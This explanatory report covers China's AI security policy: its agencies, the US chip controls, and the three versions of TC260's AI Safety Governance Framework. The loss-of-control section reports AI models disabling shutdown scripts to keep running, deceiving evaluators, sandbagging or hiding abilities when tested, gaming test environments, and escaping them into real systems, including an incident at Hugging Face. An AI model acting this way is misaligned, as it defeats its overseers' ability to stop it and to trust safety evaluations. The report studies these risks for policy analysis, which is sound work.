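# China's security policy on advanced AI and computing power

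## Who makes Chinese policy on AI security, and what the key terms mean

China's security policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the speeches, laws, standards and trade measures that the Communist Party and the government use to keep AI under control and secure the technology behind it. Officials worry that AI systems could cause harm, such as by helping an attacker break into a power grid, producing text the Party forbids or escaping human control. They also worry about access to what China needs to build these systems, especially specialised chips, the best of which are designed by American companies. Many agencies share responsibility for the policy, and some of the terms they use don't translate exactly into English.

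### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and "security" protection from enemies. When TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drew up requirements for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), it put "security" in its own English title. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, the translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, mostly uses "safety".

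Chinese regulators also use *anquan* to cover things an English reader would not expect. Under the standards that took effect in November 2025, developers must guard against 31 risks, and the first listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. For China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two named none and praised the government's preservation work instead. Colville argues from this that Western researchers overestimate how far Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety have converged. One question put to three chatbots is thin evidence for that, but the order of the list is stronger evidence. However, a regulator that puts political content first can also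 come to worry about catastrophe.

Observers who attended the same conference disagree about whether the meaning of *anquan* is changing. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo writes that the word has more often meant public safety and social stability, but that this is beginning to change. His co-contributor Alvin Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that in practice it still means security and control of information.

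### The holistic concept and the balance with development

This breadth reflects a Party doctrine, the holistic national security concept, which Xi Jinping, the Party's leader and China's president, proposed in April 2014. The government white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (Foreign Languages Press, 2025) explains it at length. The concept covers 20 domains, including the military, finance, food, the deep sea, data and AI. Political security comes first, and the government defines it as the security of the Party's rule and of the socialist system. Officials must also keep non-political risks from turning into political ones. That instruction explains a good deal about AI policy, because on this view a chatbot's answer about Taiwan is the same kind of danger as a cyberattack.

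In a second, contrasting formula, officials promise to give "equal weight to development and security", meaning that neither growth nor control should override the other. The phrase often serves as permission to build, though foreign readers can easily take it for a safety pledge. In 2023 regulators published strict draft rules for generative AI, then softened them. The call for equal emphasis came in the final version (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*).

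Translation can obscure the equal weight that the formula gives to development and security. Xi (2026) used the standard Chinese phrase for equal weight in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, but in the official English version China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

### Who has authority and who has expertise

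No single agency runs AI security. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives the fullest account of the division of labour. It identifies an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that few people have both the knowledge to test advanced models and the authority to give orders. The table applies that idea to the main bodies.

| Body | What it controls | Authority | Technical expertise |
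|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Final decisions, ideology, national security | Highest | Relies on reports from below |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), with TC260 | Online content, data, algorithms, clearance of public AI services | High | Draws on TC260 and emergency-response teams |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Intelligence and counter-espionage | High, largely out of sight | Strong on cyber threats |
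| Industry ministry (MIIT), with its think tank CAICT | Industrial policy, technical standards | Considerable | CAICT tests models |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Planning, investment, computing infrastructure | High and growing | Not mainly a technical body |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Export controls, trade measures | Real, but higher bodies can step in | Trade rather than AI |
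| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International talks | Weak at home | Depends on outside scholars |
| People's Liberation Army (PLA) | Military use of AI | Its own chain of command | Strong on cyber, little visible |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Dialogue with foreign safety institutes | None | High, through its members |

The CAC has the most direct control over companies. Firms must file public generative AI services with it before launch, and developers of the underlying models must undergo security assessments. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why content ranks so high among the risks. A Party commission on cyberspace sits above the CAC, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a post on it. Asia Society therefore expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach top leaders quickly.

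Development policy reaches the top leadership through its own channel. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees planning and science policy, and the NDRC has offices for chip supply and for AI. The NDRC can override MOFCOM when a case touches strategic technology. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, regulates the security of company networks, and its work overlaps with that of both Chen's ministry and the CAC. Foreign diplomats mostly meet officials of the foreign ministry or MOFCOM, who cannot make commitments on behalf of these other agencies.

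CnAISDA, the body foreigners most often misread, introduced itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes when it launched beside the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Unlike those institutes, which are government bodies that test models, it is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its Chinese name, which puts development before safety, translates as "AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, concluded that its main job is to represent China abroad. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but the exact relationship is unclear. Forming a network also spared the government from choosing among several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that wanted to become the national institute.

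At a CnAISDA workshop in July 2026, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao listed misuse, long-horizon loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main dangers of frontier AI, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Triolo now thinks foreigners are asking the wrong question when they ask where China's safety institute is, because Beijing prefers to spread safety work over many bodies. But Triolo also finds little public evidence that even the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the strongest evaluator among them, can legally demand access to a company's model before release, rather than relying on the developer to cooperate.

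### How much weight each kind of text carries

Chinese officials and institutions publish a great deal about AI, and outsiders often quote all of it as "China's position". The table ranks the main types of text by political weight, which differs somewhat from legal force.

| Type of text | Legal force | What a reader can infer | What a reader cannot infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | None directly | Priorities and approved wording | Which agency will act, and when |
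| Law | Highest | Duties and penalties | How strictly agencies enforce them |
| Ministry rule | Binding within its field | What a regulator demands now | Policy outside the rule's scope |
| Mandatory standard | Binding | Minimum technical requirements | Whether firms meet them |
| Voluntary guidance | None by itself | What regulators regard as good practice | That firms follow it |
| Minister's signed article | None | How one ministry ranks threats | Agreement among ministries |
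| Agency WeChat notice | None by itself | What an agency wants the public to watch for | The true scale of the threat |
| Think-tank report | None | Ideas in circulation near officials | That the government has adopted them |
| State-media comment | None | The tone that propaganda officials tolerate or want | The government's negotiating position |

A speech ranks above a law here because lower-level officials act on its wording. In November 2023, weeks after Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a CAC bureau director told a TC260 meeting to use the initiative as the guiding framework for new standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. In September 2026, the foreign ministry's spokesman likewise answered questions about AI risk with phrases from Xi's July speech, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders'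 Warnings* (2026).

The line between binding and voluntary rules is also less clear than it looks. TC260's generative AI standard is formally a recommendation, but the CAC checks models against it when companies file them, so a firm that ignores it puts its launch at risk. But in an introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET's translation of the final text, its staff doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter provisions on an industry that competes so hard and updates its models so fast. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control, is also voluntary.

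Commentary from sources at the bottom of the table can differ widely from policy. In September 2026 a *China Daily* editorial accused three American AI firms of a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. The same day, the foreign ministry's spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in general terms, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A diplomat would be unwise to treat the editorial as the ministry's view.

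### The leadership's line from 2023 to 2026

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists principles without deadlines or penalties. It calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and on governments to test systems according to their level of risk. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. Beijing has thus combined human control with a complaint about American technology policy from the start. Within days, China's ambassador to the United Nations had the text circulated as a General Assembly document.

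The following summer the Party's Central Committee set the goal of an AI safety supervision system but did not specify which risks it meant. A government official in Jiangsu Province then wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that the goal called for research on "frontier safety technology". On the ranking above, this official's interpretation counts for much less than the Committee's decision.

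Xi went further on risk in his speech of 17 July 2026. He repeated the demand for human control, called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised it in January, but about future technologies in general. Outsiders had previously seen only summaries of his main remarks on AI, so he may have mentioned the risk earlier in private.

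It is less clear what Xi means by control. Arcesati notes that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi distinguishes "inherent" risks, which arise within the technology, from "secondary" ones, which follow from it. This may reflect a worry that systems will behave unpredictably. But Arcesati doubts that the leadership shares Western researchers' concern about AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful" change, because leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects the change to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. None of the three treats the speech as proof that action will follow, and a keynote to foreign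 guests is also partly promotional.

In the same passage Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, connects the phrase to American curbs on sharing technology. The same charge could be made against China, whose government counts 20 domains of national security. The 2025 white paper denies that so broad a concept amounts to "over-securitization".

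### Chips, computing power and the US controls

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train it by feeding it enormous quantities of data and adjusting the parameters to improve its output. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use specialised chips, often called accelerators, that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. They measure the work in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

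Chip speed affects how long a training run takes and how many chips it needs. As a rough example, a run that takes 10^26 FLOPs on chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second needs 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 116 days on 10,000 chips. With chips half as fast, the developer must wait 232 days, find 20,000 chips or train a smaller model. Using more chips also takes more electricity and more connections between them, and those connections become a bottleneck.

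Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per answer than training it does. But every question requires more computing, so a popular service can need vast numbers of chips long after training ends. A chip shortage therefore limits both how capable a country's models become and how many people can use them.

Chinese engineers told Graylin in July 2026 that chips from Huawei, China's leading designer, were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese companies still trained their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware accessed through partners abroad. Huawei compensates by linking as many as 8,192 chips into one system, which helps with training but does much less to lower the cost of each answer. Several of Graylin's contacts also said that the shortage leaves less computing power for safety tests. They have an interest in saying so, but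 testing does use the same chips.

The United States began the present controls in October 2022, when its Commerce Department started requiring licences for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It tightened the limits a year later because Nvidia, an American chip designer, had made versions for China that fell just below them. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the "AI diffusion rule", which the Trump administration abandoned that May. Washington blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, reversed itself that summer, and in December said it would allow the stronger H200. The Commerce Department's Entity List also restricts sales to named Chinese companies. Graylin's contacts resented those listings and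 the chip controls more than tariffs.

Chinese leaders had concluded before the chip controls of 2022 that China could not depend on others for core technologies. After American sanctions hit the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for them. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the plan, which runs to 2030, is the first since the chip controls began. Beijing is less frank about its weakness when it writes for foreigners. In the Chinese text of its 2025 white paper, the government concedes that others still have a hold over some of China's key core technologies, but the official English translation omits that clause.

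## The AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's fullest official list of AI risks. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. Over the three versions, the focus has shifted from what AI systems write towards the actions they take.

| Version | Release date | Who prepared it | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Risks within the technology and risks in its use |
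| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | TC260 and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre | Wider effects on society, a grading scheme, principles for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260 with research institutes, universities and companies | Separate risk groups for AI agents and robots, a scheme for managing agents |

The CAC guided the drafting each time, but many other organisations took part. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, found that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei as well as government laboratories and universities. TC260 brought together 26 bodies for version 3.0, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews. Xinhua's official release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China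 Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre first. Companies that help to write the framework will have to follow the rules based on it, so it probably reflects what they think they can manage as well as what regulators want.

The Framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can still judge companies against it when supervising them, and that companies that follow it gain their users' trust (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Sheehan and Singer compare it with the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, which is also voluntary, but they expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into binding standards much faster.

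### From principles to guidelines

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in Chinese with an English translation, opens with five principles. Under the first four, regulators should be "inclusive and prudent", match their measures to the size of a risk, combine technical and administrative tools, and cooperate with other countries. The fifth, "ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi's July speech listed the same four items in the same order.

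The 2024 principles called for timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 list adds risks to human survival and development, and TC260 now wants to study common rules for "catastrophic" risks. But TC260 still calls the innovative development of AI the first priority.

The catalogue of risks comes next, in three classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from defects or weaknesses in the technology, including models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the software around them. An example is a model that makes up facts.
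- **Application risks** come from misuse, abuse or malicious use. An example is a criminal who uses a model to write attack code.
- **Secondary risks** are the effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to the possibility that AI escapes human control. An example is the loss of jobs.

In the English contents page, the same Chinese word is translated as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. TC260 did not include the third class of risks in 2024 and instead put effects on employment and social order under application risks.

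The rest of the document addresses these risks. One chapter lists technical countermeasures, grouped into the same three classes as the risks. Another sets out governance measures for the state, including regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes. According to OhmyNews, TC260 now adds sandbox entry criteria for each sector and conditions that exempt participants from liability. A chapter of guidelines covers the life cycle of an AI system, from research to deployment, operation and everyday use.

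Three appendices follow, on grading risks, managing agents and the principles of trustworthy AI. The one on agents takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, more than the other two together.

### Grading a risk: a worked example

TC260 introduced the grading scheme in version 2.0. The scheme grades how serious a risk is by the setting in which people use the system, the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 has a five-level scale, with detailed rules for each industry.

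Suppose a power company uses one AI model in two ways. In its head office, the model drafts repair reports, and an engineer reads each draft before anyone acts on it. In its control room, the model runs as an agent connected to the switching software and can cut and restore circuits across a province.

Both systems work in the same setting, electricity supply, but a switching error does far more damage than a mistaken sentence. The agent's level of intelligence is arguably higher, because it plans and carries out steps that the engineer would otherwise take. Its scale is also larger, at millions of households rather than one office. The agent should therefore be graded well above the report writer, although both run on the same model. The exact level would depend on the electricity regulator because, according to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 asks regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme.

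The grade then determines the precautions. The engineer's reading may be enough for the report writer. For the agent, the company would follow the appendix on agents, which OhmyNews likens to a personnel system. It would give the agent its own identity, grant it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve high-risk operations. When retiring the agent, the company would withdraw its credentials and stop any processes still running.

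Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that there are three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. In the same interview, included in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, acknowledged that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. If one of these weaknesses goes undetected, a company could receive a grade that is too low.

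Elsewhere, version 3.0 describes two problems that make grading even harder. TC260 reports that some models deliberately perform worse when they detect a test, so a regulator who relies on such a test will underestimate the model's level of intelligence. The scale of use is also hard to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run a copy without telling the developer. The scheme works best when the regulator knows which system is in use and where, as with the power company's agent.

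### Loss of control: from a future scenario to a present defect

Chinese writers had no settled definition of "loss of control" for AI in 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The glossary distinguishes a system that stops following its rules or human wishes from one that people can no longer operate and manage. The Framework uses both meanings, but the weight it gives each has changed.

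TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. The last, under the heading of ethics, is a future AI that obtains resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries "to seize control from humans". The wording in the official English version is that "there is a risk" of this. The Chinese is more cautious, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times translates it as only that this cannot be ruled out.

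A table at the end of version 1.0, published in 2024, matches every risk with technical measures. For uncontrollable AI it lists only one, which is that AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors should have effective emergency controls. Such controls could help if a hospital's software failed, but they would do little about a system that copied itself to computers elsewhere.

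Version 2.0 treated loss of control more seriously. TC260 added preventing it as a principle and wrote that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then seek resources and power. It proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations", and put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

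In version 3.0 much of the subject has moved from the future to the present. Among the inherent risks of models, TC260 now lists "behaviour that departs from expectations". To complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, and get round security measures. It may also deceive the people who test it, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box beside the entry gives three kinds of case, all from industry reports:

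- Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the script that would have shut them down.
- Some recognised that they were in an evaluation and lowered their performance or concealed what they had done to get a better result.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real systems outside.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can control or interrupt a model's operation and whether safety evaluations work.

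The framework's explanation of the risk has changed, as well as its tense. The 2024 version described a dangerous AI that was self-aware and wanted power. The new entry instead describes a model that breaks rules to finish what someone asked it to do. Another entry, on cyberattacks, covers an agent that pursues a legitimate goal, forms the intention to attack by itself and might cause a large incident without warning. This comes close to a concern that Western researchers often raise, that a system can do harm through the way it pursues an ordinary goal. Rebecca Arcesati may still be right to doubt that the Party leadership shares such concerns, but the experts who write for the CAC evidently share this one.

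TC260 names no models or companies in the box. The third case resembles an incident of July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In a similar but smaller incident, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, exploited a loophole in a test environment, according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026). She also reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough yet to face the "type of risk" that American companies debate. A paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, co-authored by its founder, described the behaviour of agents as "untrustworthy".

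In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Thorbecke paraphrases this as a warning that the trend could exceed human control. The Chinese sentence is a little weaker. TC260 states the acceleration as fact, but treats whether the speed and direction of AI will outrun human foresight and control as a question that needs "attention and vigilance". Even so, it is striking that a regulator's committee published this in the same month that Beijing dismissed some American warnings as fearmongering.

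The cases in the box also matter for the 2025 remedy, a one-click control. A model that can edit its own shutdown script can reach that control, so a company that wants a dependable off switch has to put it on a system the model cannot access.

### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Sheehan and Singer count the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that version 2.0 developed significantly, but version 1.0 had already addressed AI's use in weapons. In that 2024 version, TC260 wrote that AI could greatly lower the skill that "non-experts" need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also proposed that developers keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training and that providers be able to trace the end use of their systems.

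In 2025, TC260 better explained how this knowledge could spread. It warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to these weapons, and said that extremists might obtain the knowledge through a model's "retrieval-augmented generation capabilities", which let a system search outside documents to answer a user's question. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably brings in knowledge with both military and civilian uses.

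One of the 2025 safeguards was still to exclude sensitive training data, in nearly the same words as the year before. This filtering does not stop a model from finding a dangerous paper through a search tool and summarising it for the user. To prevent that, a company would have to control what the tool returns or check the answer before the user sees it.

The opening principles of version 3.0 include the promise to study common rules for catastrophic risks. The OhmyNews commentary found that the new catalogue includes all the disaster risks on the agenda of the US Congress, such as those behind proposals for kill switches and a ban on superintelligence.

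### Open-weight models

Chinese companies release many of their strongest models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In 2024 TC260 addressed the danger of such releases only indirectly. It noted that developers often build products by adapting a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, and that any flaw in that model passes to every product made from it. It also encouraged the industry to publish AI technology under open-source terms to strengthen the supply chain.

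Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 text the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 added that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". It proposed stronger assessment of flaws that spread from foundation models and open-source models, a remedy the two analysts find unsatisfying. Such an assessment could find accidental defects but wouldn't stop a criminal who alters the model deliberately.

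Version 3.0 discusses the risks of closed and open models together. It warns that the maker of a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, so the rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them, users cannot adjust them, and the model may misjudge particular situations. With an open model, other people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy after release because the copies are on other people's computers.

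The leading closed models are American, so the comparison serves Chinese companies, which promote open-weight models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and modify them. The complaint about audits is fair. The complaint that users cannot adjust a closed model's safety mechanisms is less convincing, because a user who can adjust a safety mechanism can usually weaken it too, the same fault TC260 finds in open models. The committee does not choose between open and closed models, but in two years it has gone from recommending open release to stating that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model after releasing it openly.

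### Export controls as an inherent risk

The last inherent risk on the list, at 2.1.4(c), concerns the supply chain. TC260 writes that certain countries use "unilateral coercive measures", such as technological monopoly and export controls, to create barriers to development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain. This creates a risk that China will lose its supply of chips, software, tools and services. The passage plainly describes the American chip controls, though it names no country.

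OhmyNews singles this out as the most notable clause in version 3.0, but it is not new. Version 1.0 already says, in the English text of 3.1.3(c), that certain countries use "technology barriers and export restrictions" to "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain", putting supplies of "chips, software, and tools" at risk. The 2026 wording adds "technological monopoly", which brings the clause closer to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, and "services", which extends it beyond goods, presumably to services such as rented computing power and access to foreign models.

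The neighbouring entry on computing facilities has changed more. In 2024 TC260 warned of attackers wasting computing resources and of security problems spreading from one computing centre to another. In 2026 it lists chips first among the equipment that may contain defects, vulnerabilities or backdoors, which it says could let an attacker alter a model, steal its weights or hijack a training run. China therefore fears both that it will lose access to foreign chips and that the chips it receives are unsafe.

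TC260 classes supply-chain risk as an inherent risk, which it defines as a defect or weakness of the technology, but a decision by the US Commerce Department is neither. The classification makes more sense if the concern is keeping services running, since a hospital can lose an AI system because its chips cannot be replaced as well as because its software fails. On that view, dependence on a foreign supplier is itself the weakness, which also fits the holistic national security concept. In 2024 TC260 did ask operators of computing platforms to ensure "uninterrupted infrastructure operation and service provision".

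Listing chip denial and loss of control together hides differences between them. One government imposes chip denial deliberately and could end it, whereas nobody intends loss of control, which threatens every country. The remedies can also conflict. In 2024 TC260 proposed addressing supply risk through open-source release, joint development of AI chips, and more varied suppliers, all of which mean building more AI faster, while keeping control of AI may sometimes mean building less or waiting for tests.

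The classification also matters for diplomacy. Xi spoke in July 2026 of "inherent" and "secondary" risks, and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, used the same terms on 15 September, according to PTI. A foreign official would naturally take these terms to refer to faulty or unruly machines. But TC260 counts American export controls among the inherent risks, so a Chinese negotiator could agree to work on inherent risks and then ask for chips. Neither Xi nor Guo said he meant this, but the official catalogue allows that reading. The OhmyNews article similarly concludes that the United States worries about technology escaping human control, while China worries about technology escaping the order of state and society and sees American controls as one of the causes.

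TC260 does not seem to consider the two dangers equal. The supply-chain entry is one sentence long and has barely changed in two years, while the coverage of loss of control has grown to include a principle, a passage in the preface, a box of cases and, through the new material on agents, most of an appendix.

Version 1.0 states that anyone who provides AI models and algorithms abroad should comply with "export control requirements". The committee thus expected Chinese companies to respect restrictions on AI technology, although it condemned those imposed by other countries.

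### From guidance to standards

The framework is voluntary, so it matters most if compulsory requirements follow from it. In January 2025, four months after the first version's release, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, found that the standards plans of that period included frontier risks.

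The clearest example is the labelling of AI-generated content. In version 1.0, TC260 asked for rules on visible and hidden labels so that people could tell where a text or an image came from. Sheehan and Singer report that labelling standards had taken effect by October 2025. The Framework did not necessarily cause them, since regulators may have used it to announce work already under way. Either way, companies that read it in September 2024 had early notice of the labelling requirement.

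Work on grading AI risks has moved more slowly. Ten days after the release of version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading them. In April 2026 risk grading was still among the committee's priorities for the year, along with agent safety and safety guardrails, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group in charge, with deputies from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and the state's centre for evaluating information security. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and to study whether countries could recognise each other's evaluation results.

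For AI agents, the order was partly reversed. China had already issued a standard on agent identity when TC260 published version 3.0, whose new appendix extends that standard to an agent's whole life cycle. In this case the Framework collects existing rules as well as preparing new ones. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CNR that industry associations could also contribute by collecting cases, sharing incident reports and writing group standards, some of which might later become industry or national standards.

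The record so far only partly supports Sheehan and Singer on speed. A rule on labels, which companies can follow by adding a mark to a file, took about a year. A grading standard requires agreement on how capable a system is and how much harm it could do, and TC260 took more than six months just to get one from a call for drafters to a place on a list of priorities.

### Whom the Framework is for, and what comes first

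The new version provides a test of two judgements that Sheehan and Singer made in 2025. The first was about the Framework's intended audience. If TC260 wrote the Framework mainly for foreigners, it should be read as diplomacy, but if TC260 wrote it mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, it is more likely to reflect officials' real views and be a guide to their future rules.

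Sheehan and Singer saw evidence that the framework was meant for both foreign and domestic audiences, but concluded that the audience was mainly domestic. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and published both versions in English. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, also stressed the link to the initiative. The CAC's statement on version 2.0 described a model of governance that "transcends borders", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Hong Yanqing told China Daily that the new version brought China closer to international norms. However, TC260 released the text at China Cybersecurity Week, an annual domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. The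 strongest evidence for a domestic audience was that Chinese standards followed from the framework.

In 2026 the signs of a domestic focus were as strong as before. TC260 again released the framework at the opening of Cybersecurity Week, this time in Jinan, and state television explained to Chinese companies why they should comply. Even the official notice suggests this focus. According to the notice, TC260's 2024 and 2025 versions serve the Global AI Governance Initiative, while version 3.0 responds to new trends in AI and new challenges in governing it.

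Diplomats now use the text too. The day after its release, Guo Jiakun cited it to foreign journalists who had asked about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. China Daily published an English-language opinion page, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the next day. Some passages of the framework have little to do with Chinese software companies. One of its five principles gives a leading role to the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that Beijing proposed in 2025, and its appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and, as OhmyNews renders it, a right not to be forced to take sides.

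The timing adds only weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose. Xi was expected in Washington later that month, but TC260 has published in the second week of September or just after it every year. Sheehan and Singer's reading therefore holds for most of the text, particularly the technical chapters, though the foreign ministry has found a second use for the document.

They also judged that control of political content would remain the priority in Chinese AI policy, whatever else TC260 added. But while the 2024 text listed "information and content safety" first among the application risks, with a reference to "ideological security", the 2026 text lists agents first, then robots, then cyberattacks. Wen Yuheng says this is because agents' actions in cyberspace now have effects in the physical world. OhmyNews calls the separate treatment of agents and robots the largest structural change in the document.

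According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 still covers illegal information that threatens national ideology, along with "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to manipulate what a population believes. Concern about content also appears in the technical entries. When TC260 describes attackers who trick a model with hidden instructions, the harm it mentions is that the model bypasses its guardrails and produces illegal information. A Western security engineer would probably think first of stolen data or hijacked accounts.

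The order of a voluntary list is also a poor guide to enforcement. Political content still comes first in the generative AI standards that the CAC applies before a launch, and a company that ignores the new box on deceptive models does not face the same check. Sheehan and Singer are therefore still right about binding rules, but agents now come first in the Framework, where TC260 sets out what it expects to regulate next.

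## The state security minister's list of six AI risks

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0 of its Framework, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published a list of AI risks in an article whose title translates roughly as "Build an all-round security shield for AI and promote its healthy and orderly development". TC260 sorts risks by how they arise from the technology and its use, while Chen focuses more on who might use AI against China.

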